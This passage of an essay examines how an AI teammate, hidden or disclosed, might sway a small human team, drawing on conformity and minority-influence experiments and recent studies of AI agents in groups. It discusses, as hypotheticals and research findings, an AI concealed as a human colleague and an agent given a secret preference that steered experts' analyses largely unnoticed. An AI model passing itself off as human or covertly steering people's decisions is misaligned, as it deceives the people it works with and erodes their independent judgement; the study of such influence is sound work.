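But assigned dissent also had some value. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report that it reduces the same bias, though less than real disagreement does. In another experiment with groups of three, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that groups were less inclined to keep putting money into a losing option when they had mixed preferences and also used a devil's advocate. A role-player may therefore be more useful in a team that already disagrees than in one where everyone else agrees.

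These studies are more realistic than Nemeth's, but they are weaker evidence for the second view because the dissenters chose their own words. Someone who really prefers another option usually knows the best reasons for it, while a devil's advocate has to invent some. The sincere dissenters may have done better because their arguments were better, and only Nemeth's experiments rule out that explanation.

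The two explanations have different consequences for a hidden AI. An AI instructed to disagree is a devil's advocate, but its teammates take it for a sincere dissenter as long as they don't detect it. If sincere dissent works because people believe the dissenter is sincere, an undetected Bob gets the full benefit. If it works because sincere people argue better, concealment doesn't help Bob, who has to find good objections. A capable model that can read the test logs might find better ones than Kevin would. A model with only a contrarian persona to follow might object as strongly to the product's name as to the release date, and Stuart would soon stop reading its objections.

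### Where the two views part

The first and second views make different predictions once teammates start to wonder whether Bob is an AI. Until then, both predict the same influence, because concealment gives Bob the standing of a human colleague.

| What Stuart believes | First view | Second view |
|---|---|---|
| Bob, an AI, is a person | Bob has a person's influence | Bob has a person's influence |
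| Bob, an AI, may be an AI | Little change | Bob's influence usually falls as suspicion grows |
| Bob is an AI, as the company has disclosed | Some loss, limited by social habit | Usually a loss, but a gain if Stuart thinks AIs know better |
| Kevin, a person, is an AI | Little change | Kevin's influence changes as Bob's would |

The last row separates the views most clearly, because Kevin's messages come from a person and only Stuart's belief is different. Yan and colleagues' participants often mistook human teammates for AIs. On the second view, those teammates should usually have had less influence than the ones participants recognised as human.

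Such a comparison would still be hard to interpret because participants gave the labels after the discussion. Stuart might call Kevin a bot because Kevin kept repeating an argument Stuart had already rejected. Kevin's lack of influence would then have caused the label rather than resulted from it.

Disclosure can also mean telling Stuart that Bob is an AI or telling him that Bob has instructions to disagree. Telling him that Bob is an AI resembles what Abrams and colleagues did when they introduced the confederates as historians. Disclosing the instructions is closer to what Nemeth did, and it should weaken a human Bob's influence too. A company that announces "Bob is our AI devil's advocate" discloses both at once, so if Bob then has little effect on the team, nobody will know which disclosure was responsible.

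Nemeth's results also suggest that an explanation might not repair the damage. If the company added that Bob's own analysis of the test logs favours waiting, Bob would be like the devil's advocate who was known to believe her arguments, and she did no better than the other devil's advocates. An AI that nobody had told to disagree and that objected because of what it found in the logs might keep more of the sincere dissenter's advantage after disclosure. That is a guess, since people may assume that somebody is behind whatever an AI writes.

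### Is an AI an outsider?

The prediction that Bob will lose influence if teammates suspect or are told that Bob is an AI depends on people treating "AI" as they treat "historian", as the name of a group they don't belong to. Self-categorisation theory itself gives reasons to doubt that they always will.

Who counts as an insider depends on the topic, so the same person can be an insider in one discussion and an outsider in the next. Spears describes an experiment by Lea and colleagues with four-person groups, each made up of a British man, a British woman, a Dutch man and a Dutch woman. The British and the Dutch moved further apart when they discussed whether British food is bad, while the men and the women moved further apart when they discussed whether there should be more sport on television.

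By the same logic, Bob's being an AI should matter a great deal if the team is deciding whether to replace its human testers with AI agents. It should matter less for the release date, where the team may naturally divide into people who worry about bugs and people who have promised customers a Friday release, and Bob could be on the same side as Stuart.

An outsider can also be worth listening to. Spears imagines someone alone in a forest who sees a rabbit bolt from something out of sight. The person would be sensible to be wary, because the rabbit may have noticed a predator. Spears adds that the person and the rabbit share an identity of a sort, as prey for tigers. By the same reasoning, people can presumably learn about failed tests from a language model, even if they see it as an outsider.

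Many people will credit it with more than that, and research on expertise suggests that this would raise its influence. *Stakes and expertise modulate conformity in economic choice* cites an experiment by Costanzo and colleagues in which people convinced by false feedback that they were bad at judging sizes became more likely to conform to a group that seemed to have high expertise. A new employee who has never read a test log may be in a similar position when an AI summarises 4,000 of them.

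Disclosure could therefore weaken Bob's influence in some ways and strengthen it in others, because Stuart may care less about Bob's approval but trust Bob's facts more. Bob would probably gain influence on how many tests failed, which is like an instrument reading, and lose influence on whether customers will forgive a bug, where Stuart may think a person knows better. Bob could still keep some influence on questions of value, since participants in *Moral conformity in a digital world* changed some of their moral judgements under pressure from AI avatars.

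A text chat may strengthen the label's effect, whichever way it works. Spears cites his meta-analysis with Tom Postmes, which showed that people who were anonymous within a group conformed more to that group's norms. They had less to distinguish them as individuals, so they thought of themselves and each other more as group members. Kevin, Stuart and Bob are not anonymous, but colleagues who have only ever seen each other's names know little else about each other. "Bob is an AI" might be the most striking thing Stuart knows about Bob, whereas colleagues in an office would know more about each other from years of having lunch together.

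This flexibility makes the second view difficult to refute. Its defenders can explain a drop in Bob's influence after disclosure by saying that people saw an outsider, and a rise by saying that they saw an expert. To make a testable prediction, an experimenter would have to ask Stuart before the discussion whether he would trust an AI or a colleague more on this question. Learning that Bob is an AI should then make Stuart more willing to delay the release if he said he would trust an AI more, and less willing if he chose the colleague.

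## Third view: AI members change teams in ways the conformity experiments did not study

Suppose Kevin and Stuart both want to release on Friday, Bob doesn't object, and the team goes ahead. By Asch's measure Bob has had no influence, because nobody gave up their own answer. But Bob wrote half the messages, and Kevin and Stuart spent most of the ten-minute chat replying to Bob instead of to each other. Bob also suggested early on that they judge the release by the number of open bugs, so nobody mentioned the payment page. Stuart left the chat feeling that the team could have managed without him.

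On the third view, an AI member changes a team mostly by taking over the conversation or steering it to another subject. The conformity experiments could hardly have detected this, because they involved no conversation. Asch's confederates only called out numbers, and Deutsch and Gerard used light bulbs to show the answers. The psychologists deliberately left out everything except the answers so that they would know what had made a participant give in.

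According to this view, the experiments counted changed answers and so missed much of what any member does to a team. A further claim is that AI members do these other things more than people do, or do them differently. Most of the evidence supports the criticism of the experiments better than the claim about AI.

### Borrowed words and attention

Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, tested whether using an AI affects what people later say to each other. In their first experiment, 97 people, most of them students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints, such as one about films that kept buffering. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to suggest warm, empathetic replies to some participants and formal replies that followed company guidelines to the others. Each participant then discussed the task face to face for about five minutes with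 an experimenter who did not know which version the participant had used. The experimenter asked, for instance, what approach a customer service team should agree on.

People who have just answered complaints will say words such as "response" and "please", whichever version they used. The researchers therefore counted how many words in each utterance also appeared in that participant's own session with ChatGPT, then repeated the count with sessions from people who had used the other version. "Sorry", for example, appeared in 35 of the empathetic sessions but only three of the formal ones. On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the participant's own session and 2.79 with the other sessions. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0185), and it remained when the researchers left out utterances that mentioned the AI.

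The difference is small, though, at about one extra borrowed word every five utterances. Riedl and colleagues also describe it as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, which does not fit these averages. Someone who says "sorry" more often also doesn't necessarily think differently about complaints.

In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people met by video for 40 minutes to work out why some treasure chests in a puzzle were cursed. A voice assistant called the Puzzle Master interrupted at fixed times with recorded messages. Half of the teams got useful hints, and the other half got misleading or irrelevant ones. The voice was either an actor's or robotic. Each message mentioned only some of the puzzle's objects, so the researchers could check whether teams changed how they talked about those objects in particular.

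After the Puzzle Master used a name for something central to the puzzle, the team used that name in a larger share of its own mentions of the thing, an increase of about 6 percentage points. The increase was 15 points when the Puzzle Master gave useful hints in a human voice and roughly zero when it gave unhelpful ones in a robotic voice. Teams also talked more about whatever the Puzzle Master had just mentioned, whichever name they used for it (β = 0.35, p < 0.001).

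This shift of attention matters more for Kevin and Stuart than the borrowed words do. A ten-minute chat can cover only a few subjects, so a message about open bugs takes time away from discussing failed payments even if nobody agrees with the message.

Riedl and colleagues also report that the assistant affected how much teammates agreed about strategy, as measured by a questionnaire. This result is much less reliable. The reported test statistic, F(3,65) = 5.5, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, not the reported 0.041, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The test also appears to treat the 69 participants as independent, although they worked in 20 teams and teammates affect each other's answers.

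Judging by the pronouns people used, teams with an unhelpful robotic voice seemed the most united, while teams with an unhelpful human voice rarely said "we". Riedl and colleagues think people can unite against a nuisance that is plainly artificial but find it harder to exclude one that sounds like a person. With five teams in each condition, this is only a conjecture. If it is right, an unhelpful Bob would harm the team's cohesion more while undetected than after the company has disclosed that Bob is an AI.

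Neither experiment hid the AI, and 77 per cent of the participants in the second did not regard the Puzzle Master as part of their team. No condition in either experiment had a person supply the same words. Riedl and colleagues concede that a sheet of instructions would probably have had similar effects. The experiments show a kind of influence that a count of changed answers would miss, but they do not show that an AI has more of it than a person or written instructions.

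### The most talkative member

*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, which Nia Nixon and colleagues posted in July 2026, studied a situation closer to Kevin and Stuart's. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026), undergraduates in 33 small groups had about 18 minutes in a text chat to decide whether to send a rescue team to a climber stranded near a mountain's summit with a storm coming. Halfway through, the researchers revealed that the climber had ignored weather warnings and set off without registering a route.

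In 16 of the groups, one of the three members was an AI called Clever Lamarr, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite model. Its instructions were to behave like a fellow student and to avoid the "happy to help" manner of a chatbot. The other 17 groups had only students.

Clever Lamarr wrote more than anyone else in every group it joined and contributed the least new information. Its two student teammates responded less to each other than students in the all-human groups did, and they reported a weaker sense of belonging and status. These differences were there from the start of the discussion, so they did not depend on irritation building up.

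Some of the drop in responsiveness may occur simply because students divide their replies between a student and an AI. In a group of three students, every reply to a teammate goes to a student. When the third member is an AI that writes more than anyone else, many replies will go to the AI, leaving fewer for the other student. The weaker sense of belonging is harder to explain this way. It is also the result a conformity experiment would be least likely to detect, because a student could feel unwanted and still get the decision he or she had favoured.

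The sample is small for drawing conclusions about teams. With 16 groups of one kind and 17 of the other, an experiment can reliably detect only differences between groups of about one standard deviation or more. Differences that reach significance in a sample this small tend to look larger than they are.

It is also unclear whether the students knew that Clever Lamarr was an AI. If they did, they may have felt less valued because a program had taken one of the three places, and we could infer little from the result about an undetected Bob. If they thought it was a student, they were reacting only to how it behaved. Even then, the comparison with all-human groups could not show whether the effect came from its being an AI or from its writing too much and adding little. Testing that would require some groups to include a student instructed to write constantly and add nothing.

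Other research on AI teammates leaves the same gap. *Out of sync* (2026) describes 17 student teams that worked with an AI teammate called Alex Ivy in five weekly sessions. Nine teams had a version designed for a cognitive role, and eight had one designed for a supportive role. No team had a human in Alex Ivy's place.

Outside the laboratory, *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an AI agent that joined several teams at a large technology company and acted without waiting for requests. Its arrival disrupted unspoken rules about how colleagues work together, and people had to renegotiate them. Such rules might cover who answers a question first, or how long to leave a colleague's message before stepping in. A new human colleague might break the same rules, but would probably notice if others went quiet in response.

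### Influence before anyone has an opinion

On 27 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment in which people followed an AI's preferences far more often than Asch's participants followed a majority. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* introduces the experiment, and *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, gives the full results.

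Researchers asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative had been paying for a service that advised farmers, and the specialists had to recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The specialists worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs.

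*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions in the analysis on which experts could reasonably differ. Participants had to choose between crop yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost, and between two statistical methods for comparing farms. They also had to decide whether to assess all of the cooperative's members or only the farms enrolled in the service, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more.

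A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) explains that the agent had instructions to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants knew they were working with an AI, but not that it had a preference to promote.

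Participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against the 50 per cent expected by chance. An option was about 72 percentage points more popular when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Participants who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

Asch's participants rarely gave in to a single opponent. That result is not directly comparable with the result for Claude, because Asch's confederates gave plainly wrong answers without reasons, while Claude argued for options that an expert could defend. But the contrast is a reason not to use Asch's curve to predict how much one well-informed member will influence a team on a question with no obvious answer.

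A count of changed answers can miss some of the agent's influence, and the final recommendation is the clearest example. A coin flip again set the agent's preference, but that preference had an effect of only 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). Yet the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82 per cent of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61 per cent of the time. This suggests that the agent influenced the recommendation less by arguing for it than by shaping the analysis behind it, but Herdagdelen and colleagues did not plan this test in advance, so it needs repeating.

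Bob could do the same by proposing that the team count open bugs. If the count is low, Kevin and Stuart will conclude for themselves that Friday is fine. If Bob had proposed looking at failed payments instead, they might have waited. An experimenter who asked them about Friday before and after the chat might find no change of opinion in either case, because neither had thought about it enough to have an opinion beforehand. The experimenter can detect Bob's influence only by randomly varying what he proposes, as Anthropic's researchers did.

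The participants' own accounts would not have revealed the agent's influence either. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. The AI was disclosed and detected, yet its influence seems to have gone largely unnoticed.

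Participants who left the agent out of their explanations may still have been aware of it, since someone convinced by an argument will naturally cite the argument rather than whoever made it. Participants also recalled most of their decisions accurately. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent persuaded participants or they just went along with it.

Participants may have been sensible to follow the agent. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55 per cent of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. People who see that an agent does well on work they can check have some reason to trust it on the rest. Neither research experience nor trust in AI reliably changed how far participants followed the agent, although a study of 50 people could easily miss such a difference.

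The experiment also has two limits as evidence about teams. Each participant worked alone with the agent, so nobody in Kevin's position could question what it proposed to someone in Stuart's. And no participant worked with a human assistant whose preferences were set by the same coin toss, so we can't tell how much of the 86 per cent was due to the agent being an AI. KIberblick adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. That is a smaller worry, since the main result is far too large to have come from a flexible analysis.

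### AI members also give in

Anthropic's agent kept to its preferences because it had instructions to. Without them, an AI in a team may adopt whatever the majority thinks. It would then be less influential than a confederate, and the first view would overestimate its influence.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, ran a version of Asch's experiment with AI models as the participants. They showed each model an image of a line and asked which of two other lines had the same length. In two other tasks, the models matched colours and estimated numbers of dots. The models answered correctly when they saw only the image. The researchers then added a list of wrong answers to the prompt, supposedly from earlier participants, and measured how probable the wrong answer became.

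The models became more likely to give the wrong answer as the list of wrong answers grew. In a few large models, conformity levelled off after about three or four wrong answers, as it does in people, but in most it kept rising as the list grew towards ten. Some gave the wrong answer almost every time, far more often than people do.

Other findings resembled those from experiments with people. Harder images produced more conformity, and most models conformed more when the prompt described their answers as public. They gave in more to scientists, police officers and judges than to unspecified participants, and less to children and chatbots. An AI that sees job titles beside names in a work chat might therefore yield more readily to the head of engineering than to the intern.

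Disagreement among the others reduced conformity in one model, Qwen2.5 32B, which conformed much less when 20 per cent of the listed answers were correct and hardly at all when half were. This suggests that Kevin and Stuart will sway a model little in either direction while they disagree, and more when they agree. In a triad, an AI without instructions to dissent is therefore most likely to give in when it could be the lone dissenter, and it would then lose the consistency that Moscovici thought a minority needed.

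This prediction is uncertain. Bellina and colleagues used open models, many of them small and now old, which had to answer with a single letter and could not argue. Larger models conformed less on easy images, but they were still vulnerable on images near the limit of their ability. Judging whether Friday is too early is more like judging a hard image than an easy one. But a model with access to the test logs has more than a vague impression to rely on, because earlier participants' answers can't change how many tests failed.

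Instructions can probably make an AI teammate either side with the majority or hold out against it. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) treats this behaviour as adjustable. In groups where a third of the members were agents, the experimenters set the agents to be either high in adoption or high in persistence. A company can ask for a persistent agent if it wants a dissenter. If it asks only for a helpful teammate, it may get an extra vote for the majority.

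In a larger team, that extra vote could do harm. Suppose Stuart wants to wait while Kevin and another colleague want Friday, and Bob sides with them because they outnumber Stuart. Stuart now has three opponents instead of two. In Asch's experiments, going from two opponents to three more than doubled conformity. If Stuart takes Bob for a person, he will also think that a third colleague has considered the question and reached the same conclusion, even though Bob only repeated theirs.

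### The first view's reply

Someone who holds the first view can accept nearly all of this evidence and still deny that it has much to do with AI. People dominate meetings too. One colleague can put everybody else in a bad mood, and a chair who decides what to discuss often decides the outcome. An experimenter could pay a human confederate to do any of these things, though Asch chose to study something else.

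People also fail to notice or admit influences that don't come from AI, as Asch's interviews had already shown. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and pointed to the features of the property and their own judgement. The listed price alone was enough to produce the pattern that Anthropic's researchers found with Claude.

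The reply works well against the spillover experiments, because Riedl and colleagues doubt that the effect is specific to AI. It also works against Nixon's experiment until somebody compares Clever Lamarr with an equally talkative student. But it doesn't answer the third view's criticism of the old measure, because if a human confederate can also redirect a discussion or make people feel unwanted, a count of changed answers misses those effects in human teams too.

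AI members still differ from people in stamina, though only in degree. A person who writes half the messages in a chat eventually gets tired, has other work to do or notices that colleagues have stopped replying. An AI can answer every message in the same encouraging or critical tone for months. A company can remove this difference by limiting how often Bob writes, but without a limit, few people would match the AI.

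The tendency to give in to a majority still distinguishes an AI from a confederate, but not from an ordinary colleague, who may also give in. The first view's predictions therefore apply only to AI members that hold their position. A researcher who wants to apply results about confederates to Bob should first check in the transcript that Bob behaved like one.

The difference that holds up best appears across many teams. If a company has 40 teams, each with a human Bob, some Bobs will be cautious and others rash, and their effects on release dates will partly cancel out. If all 40 Bobs are the same model with the same leaning, the effects will add up. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's researchers warned of a false consensus if many teams rely on one model with the same default preferences. If 40 teams seemed to choose independently to count open bugs, a manager would take this as strong evidence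 that it was the right thing to count. Experiments on single teams, with confederates or AI, cannot measure this effect unless someone compares the teams.

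## How far one dissenter can move a group of three

The sceptic doubts all three views because a lone dissenter such as Bob may have little effect even among people. The effect among people is indeed smaller than Moscovici's reputation suggests, and it was zero in his experiment closest to Bob's situation.

### Two dissenters among six

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux published the best-known experiment on minority influence in 1969. *A Inovação pelo Conflito de Ideias* (Santin and Wolter, 2023), a Brazilian review of Moscovici's early work, describes it in detail. Female students sat in groups of six, two of whom were confederates. They all took a colour test first, so that nobody could put a strange answer down to poor eyesight. The experimenter then showed 36 blue slides with a slight greenish tinge, and each student said aloud how bright each slide was and what colour it was. The brightness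 question was there only to make the task more believable.

In the main condition, the two confederates called all 36 slides green. The 128 participants who heard them said "green" 8.42 per cent of the time, or about three slides each. In another condition, the confederates called 24 slides green and the other 12 blue, in random order, and the 44 participants said "green" 1.25 per cent of the time. Of the 22 students who had no confederates with them, one said "green" twice and the rest never did, a rate of 0.25 per cent.

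The inconsistent pair said "green" two thirds as often as the consistent pair but had only about an eighth of the effect. Moscovici concluded that a minority's influence comes from holding the same position throughout. Accounts differ on how many participants ever said "green". Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that 32 per cent did so at least once, while Santin and Wolter report that 32 per cent never did. On either account, at least 32 per cent of participants never said "green".

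A dissenter can be consistent without giving the same answer every time. Butera and colleagues describe an experiment by Nemeth, Swedlund and Kanki in which participants could name more than one colour per slide. Some confederates always said "green", while others said "green" to the bright slides and "green-blue" to the dim ones, or the reverse. The confederates whose answers varied with brightness had more influence, and participants thought them more confident and more perceptive. By the same logic, Bob should have more influence by objecting only to releases that affect the payment page than by objecting to every release.

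After the slides, ten of the 1969 groups took what seemed to be an unrelated test. Each student sat alone and wrote down whether discs ranging from green to blue looked green or blue. Students who had sat with the consistent pair called some discs green that others called blue, shifting the boundary between the two colours by 6 to 8 per cent of the ambiguous range. Those who had never said "green" aloud were the most likely to show this shift, so counting only public answers would have missed some of the people the dissenters influenced most.

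### One dissenter

In *Studies in social influence III*, Moscovici and Lage (1976) used the same kind of slides to compare minorities, including a minority of one, with majorities. The study had 250 participants in six conditions.

| Who called the slides green | "Green" answers from participants | Change on the private disc test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control) | 1.22% | Baseline |
| One person, every time | 1.22% | None |
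| Two people, every time | 10.07% | Yes |
| Two people, some of the time | 0.75% | None |
| A unanimous majority | 40.16% | None |
| A majority that was not unanimous | 12.07% | None |

The one-person condition is the nearest match to a team of two humans and one AI (2H+1AI). Participants who heard a single consistent dissenter said "green" exactly as often as participants who heard nobody dissent, and their private judgements did not change significantly. Participants said "green" more often when there were two dissenters.

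Moscovici's general statements about minorities are hard to reconcile with this result. He and Claude Faucheux argued in 1972 that one person could be more influential than a small group, because one person is bound to be more consistent. In his 1980 prize lecture, *Influencia manifiesta e influencia oculta en la comunicación*, he still treated numbers as secondary. He said that a minority could consist of one individual, and gave the example of the film in which a single juror changes the minds of the other eleven.

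Moscovici and Personnaz gave a more cautious account in a paper the same year. They had generally used two confederates because people can dismiss one as eccentric or as having misunderstood the task. When two people independently give the same odd answer, they reasoned, the others have to attribute it at least partly to the slide. Kevin can tell himself that Bob is always like this, but he would find that harder if Bob quoted a customer who had complained about the same page.

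Zero is probably too low an estimate for a team discussion, though. Calling a blue slide green is close to absurd, and a milder claim had more influence. Nemeth, Wachtler and Endicott put six participants together with one, two, three or four confederates who called blue slides "blue-green". Participants gave that answer significantly more often than a control group did, even with only one confederate.

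The dissenter in the slide experiments also could not argue or bargain. Simply Psychology's *Moscovici and Minority Influence in Psychology* describes a study in which a lone confederate argued for a low compensation payment. He had no effect while he refused to compromise, but he influenced the group once he did. Gabriel Mugny, a social psychologist, found something similar with written messages from minority groups. Some messages were "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, and others were only "rather" in favour on some themes. Readers judged the two kinds equally consistent, but the flexible ones generally won more open agreement.

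This fits poorly with Moscovici's lecture, which listed refusing any compromise among the conditions for influence. It suggests that Bob would have more influence by saying "wait a week, or else release it to a tenth of our customers on Friday" than by repeating "wait a week" for ten minutes.

### The arithmetic of a triad

Another way to estimate what a lone dissenter can do is to calculate it from a general rule about numbers. Latane and Wolf (1981), in *The Social Impact of Majorities and Minorities*, rejected the idea that minorities work by a special process. On their account, which they call social impact theory, majorities and minorities exert the same kind of pressure, and it depends on how strong, how close and how numerous the people exerting it are. If strength and closeness stay the same, the impact of N people on one target is

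I = s × Nᵗ

where s is the impact of a single person and t is an exponent below 1. Each additional person therefore adds something, but less than the one before.

The exponent has to come from data. In one study, 1,008 students at Ohio State University signed their names under "Yes" or "No" on questions about local newspapers, on sheets that already carried up to 12 signatures. Agreement with those signatures grew with their number, with an exponent of 0.38. When people formed an impression of a stranger from one-word descriptions, the exponent was 0.49. Latane and Wolf reanalysed the "blue-green" experiment and found that an exponent of about 0.5 fitted best, so impact grew roughly with the square root of the number of dissenters.

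A target who belongs to a group shares the pressure with the other members. Latane and Wolf therefore divide the opposing side's impact by that of the target's own side. For a group of three equally strong members and an exponent of 0.5, the formula gives these results.

| Situation | Calculation | Pressure on each target |
|---|---|---|
| One against one, for comparison | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| Bob against Kevin and Stuart | √1 ÷ √2 | 0.71 |
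| Two AIs against one human | √2 ÷ √1 | 1.41 |

A person facing two opponents alone should feel twice the pressure that Kevin and Stuart each feel from Bob. With the lowest exponent, 0.38, the pressure is 1.30 on the lone person and 0.77 on each of the other two, so the ratio falls to 1.7. If Stuart has not made up his mind, he belongs to neither side, and Latane and Wolf would subtract instead of dividing. Kevin's pull towards Friday and Bob's pull towards waiting then cancel out.

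This calculation depends only on the ratio of the two sides, so one dissenter against two people should have the same impact as two against four, the split Moscovici tested. The formula therefore predicts that a human Bob would change about as many answers as Moscovici's consistent pairs did, or 8 to 10 per cent.

The formula predicts that one dissenter against five people should have nearly two thirds of the pair's impact, which is hard to reconcile with Moscovici and Lage's 1976 experiment, where the lone dissenter had none. The formula also underestimates majorities. It predicts that four against two should have twice the impact of two against four, but in the same experiment the majority got four times as many "green" answers. In Asch's experiments, adding a second opponent nearly quadrupled the errors, but the formula predicts an increase of only about 40 per cent.

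Latane and Wolf suggest that Asch's students trusted their eyes so much that only considerable pressure made any of them give way. If there is such a threshold, pressure of 0.71 may produce no visible change on a question that looks easy. The threshold should be lower on a matter of opinion. In the newspaper study, a single earlier signature swayed 20 per cent of the students who would otherwise have disagreed with it. Those students had no ally like Kevin, and dividing by the impact of a group of two, using that study's exponent, lowers the figure to about 15 per cent.

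A human Bob who only states a position would therefore probably move between none and about 15 per cent of the people he disagrees with. In 100 teams like Kevin and Stuart's, that is at most about 30 of Bob's 200 teammates. The estimate is rough because it comes from judgements about the colour of slides and the sports pages of an Ohio newspaper, which could not lose anyone a customer, but it makes the sceptic's case plausible. If an undetected AI dissenter moves nobody in an experiment, this is no evidence that it has less influence than a person, because a person might have moved nobody either.

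Latane and Wolf make a large exception for minorities whose position is demonstrably better than the majority's, like the child who remarked that the emperor had no clothes. They think only these minorities win people over completely. The sceptic's low estimate therefore applies when Bob has only an opinion. If he can post a log showing that customers are being charged twice, Kevin and Stuart will probably wait, however many people are on each side.

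### Changes that do not show in public

Moscovici's answer to the sceptic was that counting public answers measures the wrong thing. He developed this into conversion theory, which holds that when a majority disagrees with us, we assume it is probably right and worry about why we see things differently. In a process Moscovici called social comparison, we compare our answer with the majority's, perhaps go along with it, and hardly look at the slide again.

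We respond differently to a minority, at first assuming that the dissenters are wrong. If they persist despite the trouble it causes them, we begin to wonder what they can see and examine the slide to find out, a process Moscovici called validation. We keep saying "blue" because agreeing aloud would make us deviants too. But looking for green has changed how we see, and this shows once the dissenters have left and we can answer in private.

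The disc test fitted this theory, since only the consistent pair had changed private judgements. But Moscovici and Personnaz acknowledged a simpler explanation, that students who had heard the word "green" dozens of times might just have been more ready to use it.

To rule this out, they used afterimages. After looking at something blue, people briefly see yellow-orange on a white screen, and after something green they see red-purple. The 46 students did not know about these pairings, and nobody named the colour of an afterimage aloud, so they had no word to copy.

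Each student was alone with one confederate. Both first wrote down privately the colour of a blue slide and marked its afterimage on a nine-point scale from yellow to purple. Some students then read that 18.2 per cent of earlier participants had seen the slide as green, and others read that 81.8 per cent had. The confederate, who now appeared to hold either a minority or a majority view, called the slide green 15 times. The students then judged slides and afterimages privately again, first with her in the room and then after she had left.

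Hardly anyone agreed with her aloud, but when she represented a minority, participants' afterimages shifted towards red-purple, as if the slide had looked greener. In a second experiment with 28 students, the average afterimage score in the minority condition rose from 5.10 to 6.35, then to 6.59 after she left. In the majority condition, it fell slightly, from 5.06 to 4.71. Moscovici and Personnaz described the phenomenon as "more suggestive than it is firmly established".

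Two replications in the same issue of the journal justified their caution. Doms and Van Avermaet found the shift with majorities as well as minorities. Sorrentino, King and Leo tested only minorities and found the shift only in participants who were suspicious of the experiment. Moscovici and Personnaz replied to Doms and Van Avermaet that the majority's effect had appeared when the confederate left, so the two kinds of influence still differed. They added that even a complete failure to replicate would not prove that conformity and innovation were the same.

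Robin Martin later found a more ordinary explanation. The original slide let through a lot of green light, so anyone who looked at it more carefully would see more green. When Martin used a pure blue slide, the afterimages shifted in the opposite direction, whether the confederate represented a minority or a majority. In five further studies, reported in 1998, both minority and majority confederates produced the original shift, and the shift was larger among suspicious participants.

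The confederate probably made people look harder by saying something odd, rather than converting them. Bob's objection might still help a team in this way by getting Stuart to open the test log, but what Stuart thinks afterwards will depend on what is in it. Suspicion might even help, since Stuart may check the log more carefully if he wonders what Bob is up to than if he trusts him. The suspicious participants, however, doubted the experiment, not whether the confederate was human.

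The afterimage experiment also provides little evidence about dissenters who are alone. Papastamou and Prodromitis (2019), in *Size Versus Intensity of Majority and Minority Consensus to a Persuasive Message*, criticise replacing a real group with one confederate and a percentage. Participants in Paris were told that nearly one person in five shared the minority confederate's view, but Bob has no such support unless he can cite it.

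Other experiments provide stronger evidence for private influence. In 1994 Wendy Wood and colleagues pooled 97 studies from 1950 to 1991. As Santin and Wolter summarise it, majorities mainly influenced people's public responses, while minorities mainly influenced their private views on matters related to the one in dispute. Minorities also had a small private effect on the disputed matter itself, which Moscovici had not expected. Butera and colleagues add that the analysis did not support his claim that majorities change only what people say in public. The evidence therefore supports conversion theory's claims about minorities better than its claims about majorities.

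A minority's private influence can also last. Tafani and colleagues had a consistent majority or minority argue for an unusual definition of "drug". The majority won more open agreement, but the minority did more to change the definitions participants gave individually, and its effect was still there ten days later.

In *The social psychology of minority influence*, Mugny and Pérez (1991) describe minority influence as a slow process that begins with disapproval and rejection and continues through a period of incubation, so ten minutes of chat may cover only the rejection.

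Private influence also seems to depend on whether people take the dissenter seriously. Mugny ran a version of Asch's line experiment in which a minority changed private judgements but not public ones. He then repeated it with participants who had just learned that the task involved optical illusions, and had seen with a ruler that lines of equal length could look different. This time the minority had no private or public influence, because participants could already explain its odd answers. Kevin and Stuart could similarly explain Bob's answers by saying that chatbots make things up, but only if they thought Bob was a chatbot.

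### Better thinking from a dissenter who is wrong

Moscovici thought that a minority makes people examine the minority's position, but Nemeth argues that it makes them examine the whole problem, including possibilities nobody has mentioned. If she is right, a dissenter can improve a decision even while being wrong and persuading no one.

The explanation involves stress. When most of the group disagrees with us, we fear that we are wrong and that the others will disapprove. Under stress, people concentrate on whatever is most prominent, which here is the majority's answer. We are more relaxed when a minority disagrees, because we assume it is mistaken and it can do little to punish us, so we are more able to consider other answers.

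Nemeth and Wachtler tested this in 1983 with hidden figures. Groups of six looked at slides showing a standard figure and six more complicated ones, and had to find all the complicated figures that contained the standard. Three did. One was fairly obvious and the rest were difficult. Either four or two of the six people were confederates, who all named the obvious figure and the same difficult one. That difficult figure was correct in some groups and wrong in others, so there was always at least one more correct figure to find.

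Participants copied the confederates' pair of answers more often when the confederates were a majority, whether or not the answers were right. Those who heard a minority came up with more correct answers of their own without giving more wrong ones, so they were not just guessing more or trying to be different.

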